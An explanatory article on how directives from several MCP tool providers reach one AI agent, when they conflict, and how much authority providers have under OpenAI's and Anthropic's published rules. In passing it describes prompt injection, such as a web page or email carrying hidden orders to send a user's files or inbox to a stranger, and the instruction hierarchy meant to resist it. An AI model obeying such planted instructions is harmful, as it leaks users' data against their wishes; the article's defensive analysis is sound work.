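# Conflicting instructions from several tool providers in one AI agent

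## How text from many services reaches one agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by acting on other software as well as by writing answers. It acts through tools, which are functions that run at the model's request, such as one that searches a company's files or sends a message. Many agents use tools from several outside companies, called tool providers, at once. Each provider writes text that explains its tools to the model, and that text often includes directives. A directive is any text meant to make the agent act, refrain from acting or answer in a certain way. Providers write their directives without seeing one another's, so an agent can receive directives that conflict.

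The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. In July 2026, the project behind it counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program. The host, such as Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, runs the model, connects it to tools and decides what text it sees. A provider offers its tools through a server. The host creates connectors called clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server.

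### From a list of tools to an answer

The host first sends each server a `tools/list` request to find out what tools it offers. According to the specification page *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each entry in the reply has a name, usually a plain-language description, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable format for the information a call must contain. The specification's standard example is a tool named `get_weather`, with the description "Get current weather information for a location". Its schema has one required field, the location, which has its own description, "City name or zip code".

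The host then builds the context, which is all the text a model reads before it produces its next reply or action. The context includes the entries from the servers, the host's own instructions and the user's request. The model produces either an answer or a call, which names a tool and gives values for its fields. The model never contacts a server itself. The host sends the call to the right server and adds the result to the context as text. Then the model runs again on the whole context. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the developer's second request contains the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's call and the tool's output. A long task may repeat this cycle dozens of times, and the model reads the providers' descriptions each time.

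Anthropic tells developers that its model, Claude, determines when to call a tool from the user's request and the tool's description. Anthropic's *Define tools* so recommends at least three or four sentences per tool, covering when the model should use it and when it shouldn't. Under the MCP specification, a provider whose shopping baskets expire after a day should likewise say so in the description, where the model can see it. A provider who writes behavioural guidance into a description is therefore following the documentation.

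Tool names can conflict before any instructions do. Researchers launched and inspected 1,470 MCP servers from two public registries for Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* and found 775 tools whose names collided. The most common name, `search`, appeared on 32 servers. MCP doesn't require names to be unique across servers, but it recommends that hosts distinguish such tools, for instance by prefixing the name with a server identifier, as Claude Code does.

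### Where a provider can write

A chat role marks which kind of source a message to the model comes from. The usual roles are system or developer (the people who built the application), user, and tool. Much of the text from tool providers does not arrive under the tool role.

Tool definitions, which include names, descriptions and schemas, normally go in the system message. OpenAI's guide describes functions as "injected into the system message". Anthropic's API combines the tool definitions and the developer's system prompt into a single system prompt, with the tool definitions first. A vendor's description of its product therefore appears in the same message as the instructions from the company that runs the agent.

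A provider can put instructions in every part of a tool definition. The name can be up to 128 characters long, enough for `call_this_first`, and the field descriptions in the schema are free text. A provider can also demand information without any persuasive wording by marking a field as required. If a logging tool has a required field called `content`, the server can refuse a call that doesn't fill it in.

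Besides the text for each tool, MCP gives a server one field, `instructions`, for guidance about the server as a whole. A developer called it "the most direct place to tell an agent something at connect time" in *Allow setting the server `instructions` returned at the initialize handshake*, a feature request for the web publishing platform Drupal. Each host decides whether to put this text into the system prompt. In one sample instruction from a post by the protocol's project (Model Context Protocol, 2025), an agent that exports data from a database server must use another provider's product, the file system server's `write_file` tool, to store a local copy.

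The same post tests whether such text changes behaviour in 40 code-review sessions, half of them with an instruction to post comments in a particular three-step order. GPT-5-Mini followed the order in eight of ten sessions with the instruction and two of ten without it. Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in nine of ten with the instruction and all ten without it. Ten sessions for each model and condition is a small sample, though the difference for GPT-5-Mini is large. The post also warns providers that reliability depends partly on which other servers and tools are present.

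Since the July 2026 version of MCP, a provider can be less sure that its instructions field will reach the host. Earlier versions sent the field in an opening handshake. The new version has no handshake and sends it in the reply to a `server/discover` request, which Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) makes optional for clients. A host that skips the request never receives the instructions.

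Hosts differ in when they load tool definitions. Microsoft's *How to diagnose conflicts between AI agent extensions* (2026) estimates that the descriptions from a server with eight tools take up perhaps 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), and those from five such servers 10,000, before the user has typed anything. Some hosts therefore delay loading full definitions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code by default loads only tool names and server instructions when a session starts, and the model finds full definitions later through a search tool. OpenAI offers developers a similar search for its newer models. Claude Code also shortens long text, keeping the first 4,096 characters of server instructions and of any description loaded at the start, and the first 16,384 of any description found through search. A provider can mark a tool to load at the start,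 but the person who installs the server can overrule this.

A provider's text also reaches the agent in results, after the agent calls a tool. In one of OpenAI's interfaces, results come back in a message with the role "tool", and in the newer one they come back as a separate type of item. An example in the schema published by the Model Context Protocol project instead puts two tool results in a message with the role "user", in a feature that the project has since deprecated. Results vary widely in size. In Microsoft's survey, the median was 98 tokens, but one tool averaged 557,766, more than many models can take in. A result can contain the provider's own words or text from somewhere else, such as a web page or an incoming email.

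Error messages are meant to change what the agent does next. Under MCP, a host may show the model errors in the request itself, such as a call to an unknown tool, and should show it errors from running the tool so that it can correct the call and retry. One sample of the second kind reads "Invalid departure date: must be in the future." Servers are supposed to mark these results with an error flag, but many don't. Microsoft's researchers had GPT-4.1 read 5,983 results without the flag, and it judged that 3,536 of them reported errors.

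Provider text can also reach the context through things that users install or paste. A skill is a packaged set of instructions for one kind of task. In Claude Code, a short description of each skill loads at the start of a session, and the full text loads when the agent invokes the skill, according to *Context & Token Mastery*, from the third-party course CC Academy. OpenClaw, another host, includes skill entries in the prompt it assembles, according to its documentation. Plugins can bundle MCP servers. MCP also lets a server supply ready-made prompts, which enter the conversation when the user selects one. Some providers ask users to add instructions themselves. OpenAI's *Docs MCP* offers a line to copy into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read. The line begins "Always use the OpenAI developer documentation MCP server". Once the user pastes it, its place in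 the context doesn't distinguish it from an instruction the user thought of.

### One sequence, many authors

MCP keeps servers separate. Each has its own client, none can read the whole conversation, and under MCP's design principles, servers should not be able to "see into" other servers. But the host is responsible for combining the input from all the clients, and the separation ends there because the model receives that input as a single sequence of tokens.

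An example from OpenAI uses a prompt format called harmony, in which the whole context is a single string with special markers to show where each message begins and ends. In the developer message, the instruction "Always respond in riddles" appears a few lines above the definitions of two tools, whose descriptions look like code comments. If two vendors had written those tools, their descriptions would follow one another in the same block.

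A language model computes each new token from all the tokens before it, so any sentence in the context can influence any later action, including a call to another company's tool. Microsoft reports that an extension that improves an agent's work when installed alone can worsen it when even one other extension is present, although its article gives no figures. Labels and role markers help a model tell sources apart, and developers train models to use them, but they are still tokens and cannot block anything the way an operating system stops one program from reading another's memory. A server's label may also be unreliable, because MCP lets each server report its own name and version, does not verify them, and advises hosts not to rely on them for security.

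This arrangement makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows that person's wishes instead of the user's. A typical case is a web page with a hidden instruction to email the user's files to a stranger. Anthropic warns that servers that fetch outside content can expose Claude Code users to prompt injection. Instructions from honest providers reach the agent by the same routes as instructions from attackers.

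Model developers' main answer to disagreement between sources is an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources to determine whose instructions the model should follow. OpenAI bases the ranking on chat roles. In its API documentation, it gives instructions in the system or developer role precedence over those in the user role. But a role identifies the channel through which text arrives, not its author. A provider's tool description can arrive in the system message while the same provider's results arrive under the tool role. Two rival providers' descriptions arrive under the same role, so the role alone can't settle a conflict between them. Developers' published rules cover how much authority a provider should have, but experiments are needed to find out which text a model actually follows.

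### The tracker and the document store

Suppose a small firm connects its agent to a project tracker and a document store made by different companies. The host loads all tool definitions at the start. The context, without its formatting, might contain the following.

| Place in the context | Author | Text |
|---|---|---|
| System message, opening | The host's developer | You are an office assistant. Use the tools below when they help. |
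| System message, description of `tracker_log` | Project tracker | Records work on a project. Every action you take must be logged here, with its content. |
| System message, description of `docs_open` | Document store | Opens a stored document. Its content must never be sent to another service. |
| System message, description of `docs_save` | Document store | Saves text as a document in a chosen folder. |
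| User message | The user | Summarise the lease for the Leeds office and file the summary. |

The agent calls `docs_open`, which returns the text of the lease as a tool result. The agent then writes a summary and saves it with `docs_save`. So far, the text has passed only between the document store and the agent. But the tracker's description includes a request to log both actions with their content, so the lease would go in one entry and the summary in the other. The document store's instructions prohibit sharing the lease with other services, and the summary draws on it.

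Each directive is reasonable on its own. Firms keep complete logs to check later what an agent did, and they restrict where contracts go because contracts contain confidential terms. Neither vendor wrote its directive with the other in mind. The user mentioned neither logging nor confidentiality and may never have seen either description.

A change in the host's settings can keep the agent from seeing the conflict. If the host defers loading tool definitions, the agent may search for document tools, find `docs_open` and `docs_save`, and finish the job without loading the description of `tracker_log`. It then logs nothing, so the lease stays private. If the tracker's vendor later moves its sentence from that description to the server instructions, Claude Code will load it when the session starts, before the user has asked for anything.

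## What makes two directives conflict

Directives conflict when no available course of action satisfies all of them. A course of action is everything the agent does in a task: its calls, their order and its answer. If *S*(*d*) is the set of available courses of action that satisfy a directive *d*, then the directives *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ conflict when *S*(*d*₁) ∩ … ∩ *S*(*d*ₙ) is empty.

By this definition, whether directives conflict depends on the task. An agent that never opens a document can follow both the tracker's instruction to keep a full log and the document store's ban on sharing. They conflict only when the user asks for a summary of the lease. The agent could then log everything, which satisfies the user and the tracker's vendor, or log nothing, which satisfies the user and the document store's vendor, but it can't satisfy all three.

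Whether two directives conflict also depends on how the agent reads them. If "every action you take" covers only work on projects in the tracker, the agent can summarise the lease without logging that action. A directive that ends with "where possible" gives way to others, so it rarely conflicts with them.

### Conflicts among three or more

The lease example involves three directives, any two of which are compatible. Directives from providers alone can conflict in the same way. Suppose provider A writes "run me before B", provider B writes "run me before C" and provider C writes "run me before A". If the task needs each tool once, none of the six possible orders satisfies all three directives.

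| Directives | Orders that satisfy them |
|---|---|
| A before B, B before C | A, B, C |
| B before C, C before A | B, C, A |
| C before A, A before B | C, A, B |
| All three | None |

Longer loops work the same way. Ten providers can write directives that an agent can follow in any group of nine but not all together, so checking pairs doesn't find every conflict. An agent with 15 extensions has 105 pairs to check, but 455 groups of three and 32,752 combinations of two or more.

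Telephone companies have dealt with loops of this kind. Customers choose features such as voicemail from a catalogue, and the network applies them to a call in sequence. If do-not-disturb comes before call logging, it blocks the call before the log can record it, so the catalogue needs a rule that logging comes first. *Developing Approaches for Solving a Telecommunications Feature Subscription Problem* (Lesaint, Mehta and colleagues, 2014) treats each feature as a point and each such rule as an arrow. A customer's choices are consistent exactly when the arrows form no loop, which a computer can check in time proportional to the number of features and rules. When there is a loop, choosing the best features or preferences to drop is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

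Either calculation is feasible for an agent with a handful of tools. Getting the rules is harder, because tool providers write them as sentences inside descriptions, whereas the telephone catalogue lists them in a form that a program can read.

### Problems that resemble a conflict

Microsoft researchers use the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that are reasonable on their own make an agent less effective when they are present together. The agent may take more steps, use more tokens, recover badly from errors or fail the task. Conflicting directives can cause this interference, but it can also occur when the agent could satisfy every directive. A precedence rule helps only with conflicts, because all it does is decide which of several conflicting directives the agent follows.

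Contradictory guidance is a true conflict. In an example from Microsoft's June 2026 article for developers, a tool description includes the line "always use the v3 SDK" (an SDK is a kit of code for using a service), while the team's own instruction file includes "we use the v2 SDK for legacy compatibility". The agent can't follow both in the same piece of code. According to the article, the outcome depends on the order of the text, how strongly each author worded the instruction and what the model learned in training, and it can change between runs.

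Tool descriptions can match the same request without conflicting. In another of the article's examples, a developer asks the agent to "set up auth for my app". One tool is described as a way to "manage authentication settings" and another as a way to "configure identity and access". Neither vendor forbids use of the other's tool, so the agent can choose either without disobeying anyone, though it may choose the one the developer didn't mean. More specific descriptions would help, and so would asking the developer. The article maintains that most hosts don't support such questions, but some models do ask them. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) reports that, in tests with closely matching tools on two servers, Claude Sonnet 5 tended to ask for clarification, while GPT-5.4 often picked a tool without asking.

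Providers can also compete for the same task. Two servers may both come with instructions to call them during "project setup", or the word "deploy" may trigger three skills. If each provider only asks the agent to use its product, the agent can follow all the directives by using every product, though this could leave the user with three unwanted deployments of the same program. The directives conflict if one provider adds "use only this tool to deploy" while the others still ask the agent to use theirs.

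Tools can also give the agent contradictory information. Microsoft's researchers considered adding GitHub's server to Magentic-One, an agent system that already had a web browser and a command-line terminal. GitHub stores code in branches, which are parallel versions of a project. Switching branches in the browser doesn't switch them in the terminal, so the two can show different current branches and both be correct. The agent has to work out which copy of the project the user's task concerns, and ranking the providers wouldn't help with that.

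### Tools that share a name

Two providers can give their tools the same name without disagreeing about what the agent should do. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) classes these collisions as merge errors, because each server's description of its own tools is honest and the fault appears only when a host combines the lists. A host can't pass the duplicates on because, as Tyler Payne of Microsoft Research explained in a talk (Easterbrook and Payne, in *Tool-space Interference*), model providers' interfaces reject requests in which two tools have the same name. OpenAI's kit for building agents stops with an error when it finds duplicates, while other hosts rename the tools.

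Renaming works only if the host sends each call to the right server. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has repeatedly failed at this. In the forum report *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a user had connected GitHub and the note-taking program Obsidian, and each offered a tool named `get_file_contents`. A call meant for Obsidian went to GitHub's tool and failed because it lacked `owner`, a field that only GitHub's tool requires.

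Cursor later prefixed tool names with server names, but the problem persisted. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that Cursor always ran whichever of two same-named tools came first in its list, even when the model had chosen the other. The user's configuration file determined the order of the list.

In another forum report, *Cursor MCP client confused by multiple tenants of same system*, a business software developer described the same fault in a January 2026 build. Each of the developer's customers had a separate server with identical tools, and Cursor sent every call to one customer's system. According to a reply, version 2.3.21 had fixed this known issue, but only users with servers on their own machines had confirmed the fix, and this developer's servers were remote. Another user couldn't reproduce the fault. This mistake is harder to notice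 than the one with GitHub and Obsidian because the tools are identical. The wrong server accepts the call, so an edit meant for one customer could change another's records without an error message.

Shared names are common in plugins as well. For *Packaged, But Not Portable*, Sahu (2026) collected 68,072 plugins from public code repositories. Of the 94,837 distinct skill names, 28% appeared in more than one plugin. Among plugins that supplied at least one named skill, command or similar component, 81% shared a component name with another plugin, and 74% shared one with a plugin from a different owner. The most widely shared name, `code-reviewer`, appeared in plugins from 300 owners.

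These figures measure how many collisions are possible, not how often a user installs two plugins that collide. The risk is probably greatest for common jobs such as code review, where authors tend to choose the obvious name. A common plugin standard published in July 2026 has no namespaces, which would tie each name to its provider, and no rule for which plugin prevails. Some hosts have their own rules, and one documented its rule as "the first one it encounters".

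### Too many tools and too much text

An agent can also miss a directive because its context is overcrowded. Most servers in Microsoft's 2025 survey had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256, and the next ten each had more than 100. OpenAI accepted at most 128 tools and recommended fewer than 20. Two popular servers, GitHub (91 tools) and Playwright (29 tools for controlling a browser), would together nearly reach OpenAI's 128-tool limit.

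Long results add to the problem. Sixteen tools in the survey returned more than 128,000 tokens from a single call, too many for GPT-4o to process. Microsoft's researchers cite studies in which large sets of tools reduced some models' performance by up to 85%, and long results by up to 91%. These are worst cases from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers expected newer models to handle large sets of tools better. Sahu cites a milder effect, with tool selection accuracy falling from 93.1% to 87.1% as the list of tools grew.

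Hosts sometimes cut text to make room. One host that Sahu describes gives its list of skills 2% of the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can read, and silently leaves out any skills that don't fit. The agent can't follow a directive that its host has removed, so a vendor who sees only the agent's behaviour could easily think that a rival's directive had overridden its own.

### Telling a conflict from overcrowding

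Microsoft's article for developers gives a procedure for finding out which problem an agent has.

1. Measure how well the agent does with no extensions.
2. Add extension A, then B, then C, measuring again after each addition.
3. If performance drops when C arrives, remove one extension at a time. Test A with C, B with C, and C alone.

If extension C helps on its own but harms performance whenever extension A is present, the two have a pairwise conflict. If C harms performance whenever the number of extensions passes some threshold, the context is overcrowded. Developers can fix a conflict by changing the instructions in the extensions, and overcrowding by shortening or removing text. The article's "pairwise conflict" is broader than the definition used here, because it includes descriptions that merely overlap.

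The article compares the gain from the whole set of extensions with the gain from each one alone. In its example, which uses invented numbers, extension A improves outcomes by 15% and B by 12%, but together they improve them by only 10%. That is 17 percentage points less than the 27% expected from adding the two gains.

Some shortfall from 27% would be normal even without interference, because mistakes that both extensions correct count only once. But overlap alone shouldn't push the result below the 15% that A achieves by itself, so 10% suggests that the extensions interfere with each other. The developer would do better to install only A. The article is also wrong to treat a joint gain of 20% as a sign that the extensions reinforce each other, because 20% is still less than the sum of the separate gains.

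The procedure misses conflicts that involve three or more extensions. If A must run before B, B before C, and C before A, each extension works alone and so does every pair. Performance drops only when the third is added, which looks like the effect of too much text. A developer could check by replacing one of the three with an unrelated extension of about the same length. If the problem disappears, the amount of text probably wasn't the cause.

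If A and C conflict, C appears to be at fault only because the developer added it later. A model's choices can also vary between runs, so each combination needs several runs before a small difference is meaningful.

### What telephone engineers learned

Software engineers faced this kind of failure long before AI agents existed. In telephone software, a feature is an addition to the basic service, and the "feature interaction problem" arises when features that work correctly alone behave wrongly together. *Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) gives a standard example of a customer who has both call waiting and call forwarding when busy. If a second call arrives during a conversation, call waiting should alert the customer, but call forwarding should send the call to another number, so the network can apply only one of them.

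Suppose that, when each runs alone, feature *F*₁ has property *φ*₁ and feature *F*₂ has property *φ*₂. Calder and colleagues describe an interaction as a case where the combined system does not have both properties. *Feature Specification and Refinement with State Transition Diagrams* (2014) similarly defines a conflict as a case where developers can add either feature to a system, but not both.

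Such interactions were common. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight ordinary telephone features. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 had documented interactions, 37 in all. Some resembled name collisions. For example, briefly pressing the switch that hangs up the phone sent a signal called "flash", which could add a person to the conversation under three-way calling but switched between two calls under call waiting. The network usually dealt with the ambiguity by turning one feature off.

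One lesson was to test components together as well as separately. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes two plugins for WordPress, a web publishing system. One replaces `[:weather:]` with a forecast, and the other turns `:]` into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the end of `[:weather:]`, and the weather plugin no longer recognizes the tag. Anyone who examined the pair could foresee this, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of plugins.

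Engineers therefore also try to limit the damage from interactions they haven't foreseen. They can isolate components, as Android does by keeping apps out of one another's files. This is harder with tool descriptions, because the model reads them all in one context. Engineers can instead choose a safe default. If several parts of a self-driving car request different speeds, the car can take the lowest. If several Android apps can open a video, the system lets the user choose. These defaults work because they suit a particular kind of decision, so they don't transfer easily to an agent that handles many kinds.

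A default can compromise between directives instead of choosing one. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, note that existing methods generally keep one feature and disable the others. In case studies with drones, they instead had the system relax the conflicting requirements automatically. For the lease, a similar default could log that the agent opened a document and wrote a summary, but leave out the text of both. The tracker's vendor would get a less complete record than it asked for, and the lease would stay private.

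Some interactions are useful. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes a telephone system with several ways to handle a busy line, such as voicemail or forwarding. The system applies only the available option with the highest priority. The designers intended this option to override the others, and the arrangement lets them add new options without rewriting old ones. Interactions between tool providers can also be useful, as with the database server that relies on another provider's file tool.

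Competition between companies made the telephone problem harder. As Calder and colleagues observed, businesses in an open market keep the details of their services private and can't change their competitors' services. Standard interfaces don't prevent interactions, because they fix the format of messages but not what the services should do. The same is true of tool schemas in MCP. Calder and colleagues concluded that the network would have to handle interactions between different companies' services while they were running, though most systems for doing so were still prototypes in 2002. They expected social, commercial and possibly legal forces to decide whether the service providers, their software suppliers, the network operator or even the users should be responsible for a failure that involved several companies' services.

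## Whether a tool provider has authority over the agent

A source has authority over an agent if the agent should follow its instructions simply because they came from that source. A user who asks for a summary in French has this kind of authority, since the agent doesn't need to know why the user wants French. A tool provider's authority is less clear. Model developers publish rankings of instruction sources, but these don't give tool providers a definite place.

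### The first ranking

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI compared a language model to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, which gives a program full control of the computer. To fix this, they gave system messages the highest privilege, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and finally tool outputs. In their example, a user asks an assistant to read the latest email, which contains an order to forward the whole inbox to the sender. The order arrives as a tool output, so it shouldn't override the user's request.

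The researchers wanted models to follow lower-ranked instructions that were aligned with higher-ranked ones, meaning that they had the same goals and rules. For instance, a user could tell a car-selling chatbot to speak Spanish. A misaligned instruction either opposed a higher-ranked one or had nothing to do with it. To simplify matters, the researchers assumed that every instruction in text from browsing or tools was misaligned. They inserted instructions into search results and trained the model to answer as though it had never seen them.

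This ranking covers a vendor's tool results, but its treatment of tool descriptions assumes that only the application developer can supply the system message, which lists the tools. That assumption no longer holds, because under MCP the system message often includes vendors' text. The tracker's instruction to log every action would therefore have the highest privilege in a tool description and the lowest in a tool result.

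OpenAI soon adopted a similar ranking as policy. Its first Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, ranked the platform first, then the developer, the user and the tool, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By October 2025, OpenAI had replaced the tool rank with a category called "No Authority". In principle, an agent must follow a directive of the lowest rank unless a higher-ranked party objects, but it never has to follow a directive with no authority. The change was smaller in practice because the first version already required models to treat instructions in tool outputs as information.

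### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the most authority to root rules, which nobody can override, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then guidelines, which are weak defaults. Tool messages rank below all of these, along with the model's own messages and quoted text, which includes anything in quotation marks or in a data format such as JSON.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it made the change because models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject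 to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous version and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

Some of the additions do affect tool providers. OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk, and it tells models not to get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act. A new section covers how models should use context, including tool results. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), preferences a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. For example, a model might guess from the presence of a tracker that the user likes full records, but that guess couldn't override the user's explicit request to keep a lease private.

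Someone with authority can delegate some of it to text that has none. In one example from the 2025 version, the developer of a shop's assistant quotes a customer's preferences and tells the model to use them for style only. The customer wants every reply to end with a thank-you and wants any shipping discount they ask for. The model should add the thank-you but refuse free shipping, because the developer delegated authority only over style.

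Delegation can also be implicit. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's `AGENTS.md` file, even without mentioning the file. For instructions in tool outputs, OpenAI tells the model to

- ignore those that are clearly unrelated to the task
- follow those that are clearly intended and low risk
- ask about those that the user might have intended but that could have serious side effects
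- otherwise make its best guess and point out the assumption in its answer.

The model should also consider how much the user probably knows about the instructions and how much control the user has over them. An `AGENTS.md` file in the current project deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

These rules fit tool results better than tool descriptions. The 2025 version puts a tool's documentation in a system or developer message, where unquoted instructions have the authority of the message that contains them. Read literally, this rule gives a vendor's sentence the developer's authority if the host presents it as plain text, and no authority if the host presents it as JSON. OpenAI probably didn't intend formatting to matter so much. It also tells models to work out where untrusted text begins and ends in a message, even without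 quotation marks, and to treat that text as quoted. A model that identifies a vendor's sentence inside the developer's message can therefore treat it as lacking the developer's authority.

The definition of "developer" covers customers of OpenAI's API, but in ChatGPT it can also include outside companies that create extensions, such as custom versions of the chatbot. A company could therefore be a developer in one product and only a tool provider in another.

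### Anthropic's constitution and the MCP specification

Anthropic names three "principals", the parties whose instructions Claude should act on: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users. Claude should trust operators roughly as an employee trusts a manager, within limits Anthropic sets. Tool outputs, documents, search results and other AI agents are not principals, and Claude should treat instructions from them as information.

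Connecting a tool provider's service therefore does not make the provider a principal. The maker of the document store would be an operator if it built its own assistant on Claude, but it is not one in an assistant that another company runs. Tool descriptions are harder to classify because they share the system prompt with the operator's instructions.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies less on fixed rules than the Model Spec does. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out most rules for itself. This could help when a vendor has a good reason for a demand that no ranking accounts for, but it also makes the agent's behavior harder for a vendor or host to predict.

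The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification addresses trust in tool providers but doesn't rank them. Its November 2025 version requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Annotations are optional labels for a tool's behaviour, such as a hint that it only reads data. Kanellopoulos reports in *Tool Metadata Poisoning* that the same version extends this caution to tool descriptions and states that the protocol can't enforce it.

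Trust in this sense is mostly about whether to believe a provider. A well-known company can describe its tool accurately and still demand more than its customers agreed to, so a host that accepts the description as true must still decide whether the agent should obey the company's instructions.

### The argument for limited authority

The rules on delegation suggest an argument for giving providers some authority, but not much.

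1. Authority over the agent comes from the user and the operator, within limits set by the model's developer.
2. Connecting a service delegates only the authority that the agent needs the provider to have in order to use the service.
3. Therefore, a provider's directive binds the agent only on how it uses that provider's own tool.

Both companies' documents support the first premise. The second premise resembles the principle of least privilege in computer security, under which each program gets only the access its job requires. OpenAI cites that principle when it tells models to act within a scope that they and the user both understand.

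A tool provider can tell the agent how to use its tool once the agent has a reason to use it. For example, a payment company can tell the agent to get a customer number before issuing a refund. It can't oblige the agent to call its tool in every conversation or to avoid a competitor's tool, since the agent can issue refunds without doing either. An instruction like "Always use this tool first" concerns the vendor's own tool, but the agent can use the tool without following it.

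### Providers have stakes of their own

The first premise is too strong. A courier who enters a warehouse has to follow its safety rules, even though the courier works for a different company that didn't write them. The warehouse owner has the right to set those rules because they own the building. A tool provider likewise has the right to set conditions on its own service, whether or not the user delegates any authority to it.

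This objection changes the source of the provider's authority more than its extent. A warehouse owner can require a courier to wear a helmet indoors but can't choose the courier's next delivery. The courier can also refuse to enter. Similarly, an agent that can't meet a provider's conditions should not use the tool and should tell the user why.

Some of a provider's interests depend very little on whether the agent obeys it. If a vendor allows 60 calls a minute, its server can refuse any calls beyond that. A warning that a tool permanently deletes an account doesn't need authority either, because the user would want the agent to know this no matter who wrote it.

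Restrictions on data use are a harder case. Once the agent receives a result, the vendor's server can't control where the agent sends it. For example, a publisher that licenses legal commentaries might forbid customers to copy them into other services, which restricts how the agent uses other companies' tools. If a provider has no authority over that use, the agent could ignore the rule. But the customer may have signed a contract with the same restriction. The customer would then have a duty to the publisher to comply, and the agent acts for the customer.

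A provider's directive can also bind the agent on how it uses the tool's data, to the extent that the customer has agreed to the restriction. The tool's description is evidence of that agreement but not proof, because the provider can write stricter terms there than in the contract. Agents seldom have the contract to check, so when a restriction would block the user's task, they may have to ask whether the customer agreed to it.

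### What connecting a service delegates

Users also probably don't read most tool descriptions, which can run to thousands of words. Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, notes that some MCP clients show users a tool's description at first but don't tell them when it changes. Installing a tool therefore doesn't mean the user knowingly agreed to text the vendor added later.

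People often delegate without knowing the details, so connecting a service can delegate some authority even if the user hasn't read the tool's description. Someone who hires a plumber accepts that the water will be off for an hour, even if they know nothing about plumbing, but they haven't agreed to let the plumber rearrange the kitchen. The sensible test for a tool is what a reasonable user would expect from connecting a service of that kind. This supports a narrow reading of the second premise, under which unread text can govern ordinary details of use but can't create surprising duties. A later change to the description would count only if it passed the same test.

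A tool's authority also depends on who connected it. An employer might install the tracker because a regulator requires full records of certain work, and might tell the host's administrator to log everything. The duty to log then has the employer's authority and could override an employee's preferences, even if it appears in the agent's context only in the vendor's description. If an employee adds a similar tracker for convenience, the vendor's instructions have no more authority than the employee does, so they couldn't override the employer's rules.

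An agent may not be able to tell these cases apart, because its context could contain the same description in the same position in both, with no record of who installed the server or why. OpenAI recommends that developers tell the model enough about each tool for it to judge how trustworthy the tool is and how much the user knows about the tool's output. A sentence from the host such as "The firm requires a full log of client work" would give the agent more reason to keep the log than any wording from the vendor, because it shows that someone with authority wants the log.

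### Information and commands

A more basic objection is that any explanation of how to use a tool is also an instruction to the agent. Even the field description "City name or zip code" in MCP's weather example is in effect an instruction to supply one of the two. If such text had no influence, the agent couldn't use the tool.

One way to separate information from commands is to rewrite a directive as a plain report of how the tool works or what its vendor wants, and then ask whether the agent still has a reason to comply. This is a better test than grammar. "Give dates as YYYY-MM-DD" is an imperative, but the agent has its own reason to comply because the format helps the call succeed. "All responsible agents log their work here" is phrased as a statement, though its purpose is to make the agent log its work. The directives below are invented.

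| Directive | The same point as a report | Reason to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Give dates as YYYY-MM-DD. | The server rejects other formats. | The call would fail otherwise. |
| Ask before deleting a folder. | Nobody can recover a deleted folder. | The user could lose files. |
| Make no more than 60 calls a minute. | The vendor limits each customer to 60 calls a minute. | The vendor could suspend the user's account. |
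| Always use this tool before any other. | The vendor wants agents to use its tool first. | None, unless the user or operator also wants this. |

In the first three rows, the agent complies because of the task or the user's interests, so it treats the directive as information to weigh. In the last row, only the vendor's authority could give the agent a reason to comply, so the directive would have to work as a command. An agent can still act on a directive it treats as information. For example, if a vendor writes that its tool is the only one with current prices, the agent can use that claim to choose a tool, as long as it has reason to believe the vendor.

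The test is limited because a vendor can attach a reason to almost any demand, for instance by claiming that results are unreliable unless its tool runs first. The agent then has to judge whether the claim is true, and it may have little evidence beyond the vendor's word.

### The lease again

In the tracker and document-store example, the agent treats the tracker's directive as a report that the tracker's vendor wants a copy of everything the agent does. Neither the user nor the developer has asked for that, and the agent can summarise the lease and file the summary without sending that copy, so the directive doesn't bind the agent.

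The agent also has reasons not to comply. OpenAI counts a tool call containing sensitive user data as a side effect, which models should minimise, and warns that even a reputable tool can be risky if the recipient asks for information the task doesn't require. According to Cornelißen, the 2026 version adds that information suitable for a private reply may be inappropriate in an email or a shared document. The same reasoning would apply to a project log that many colleagues can read.

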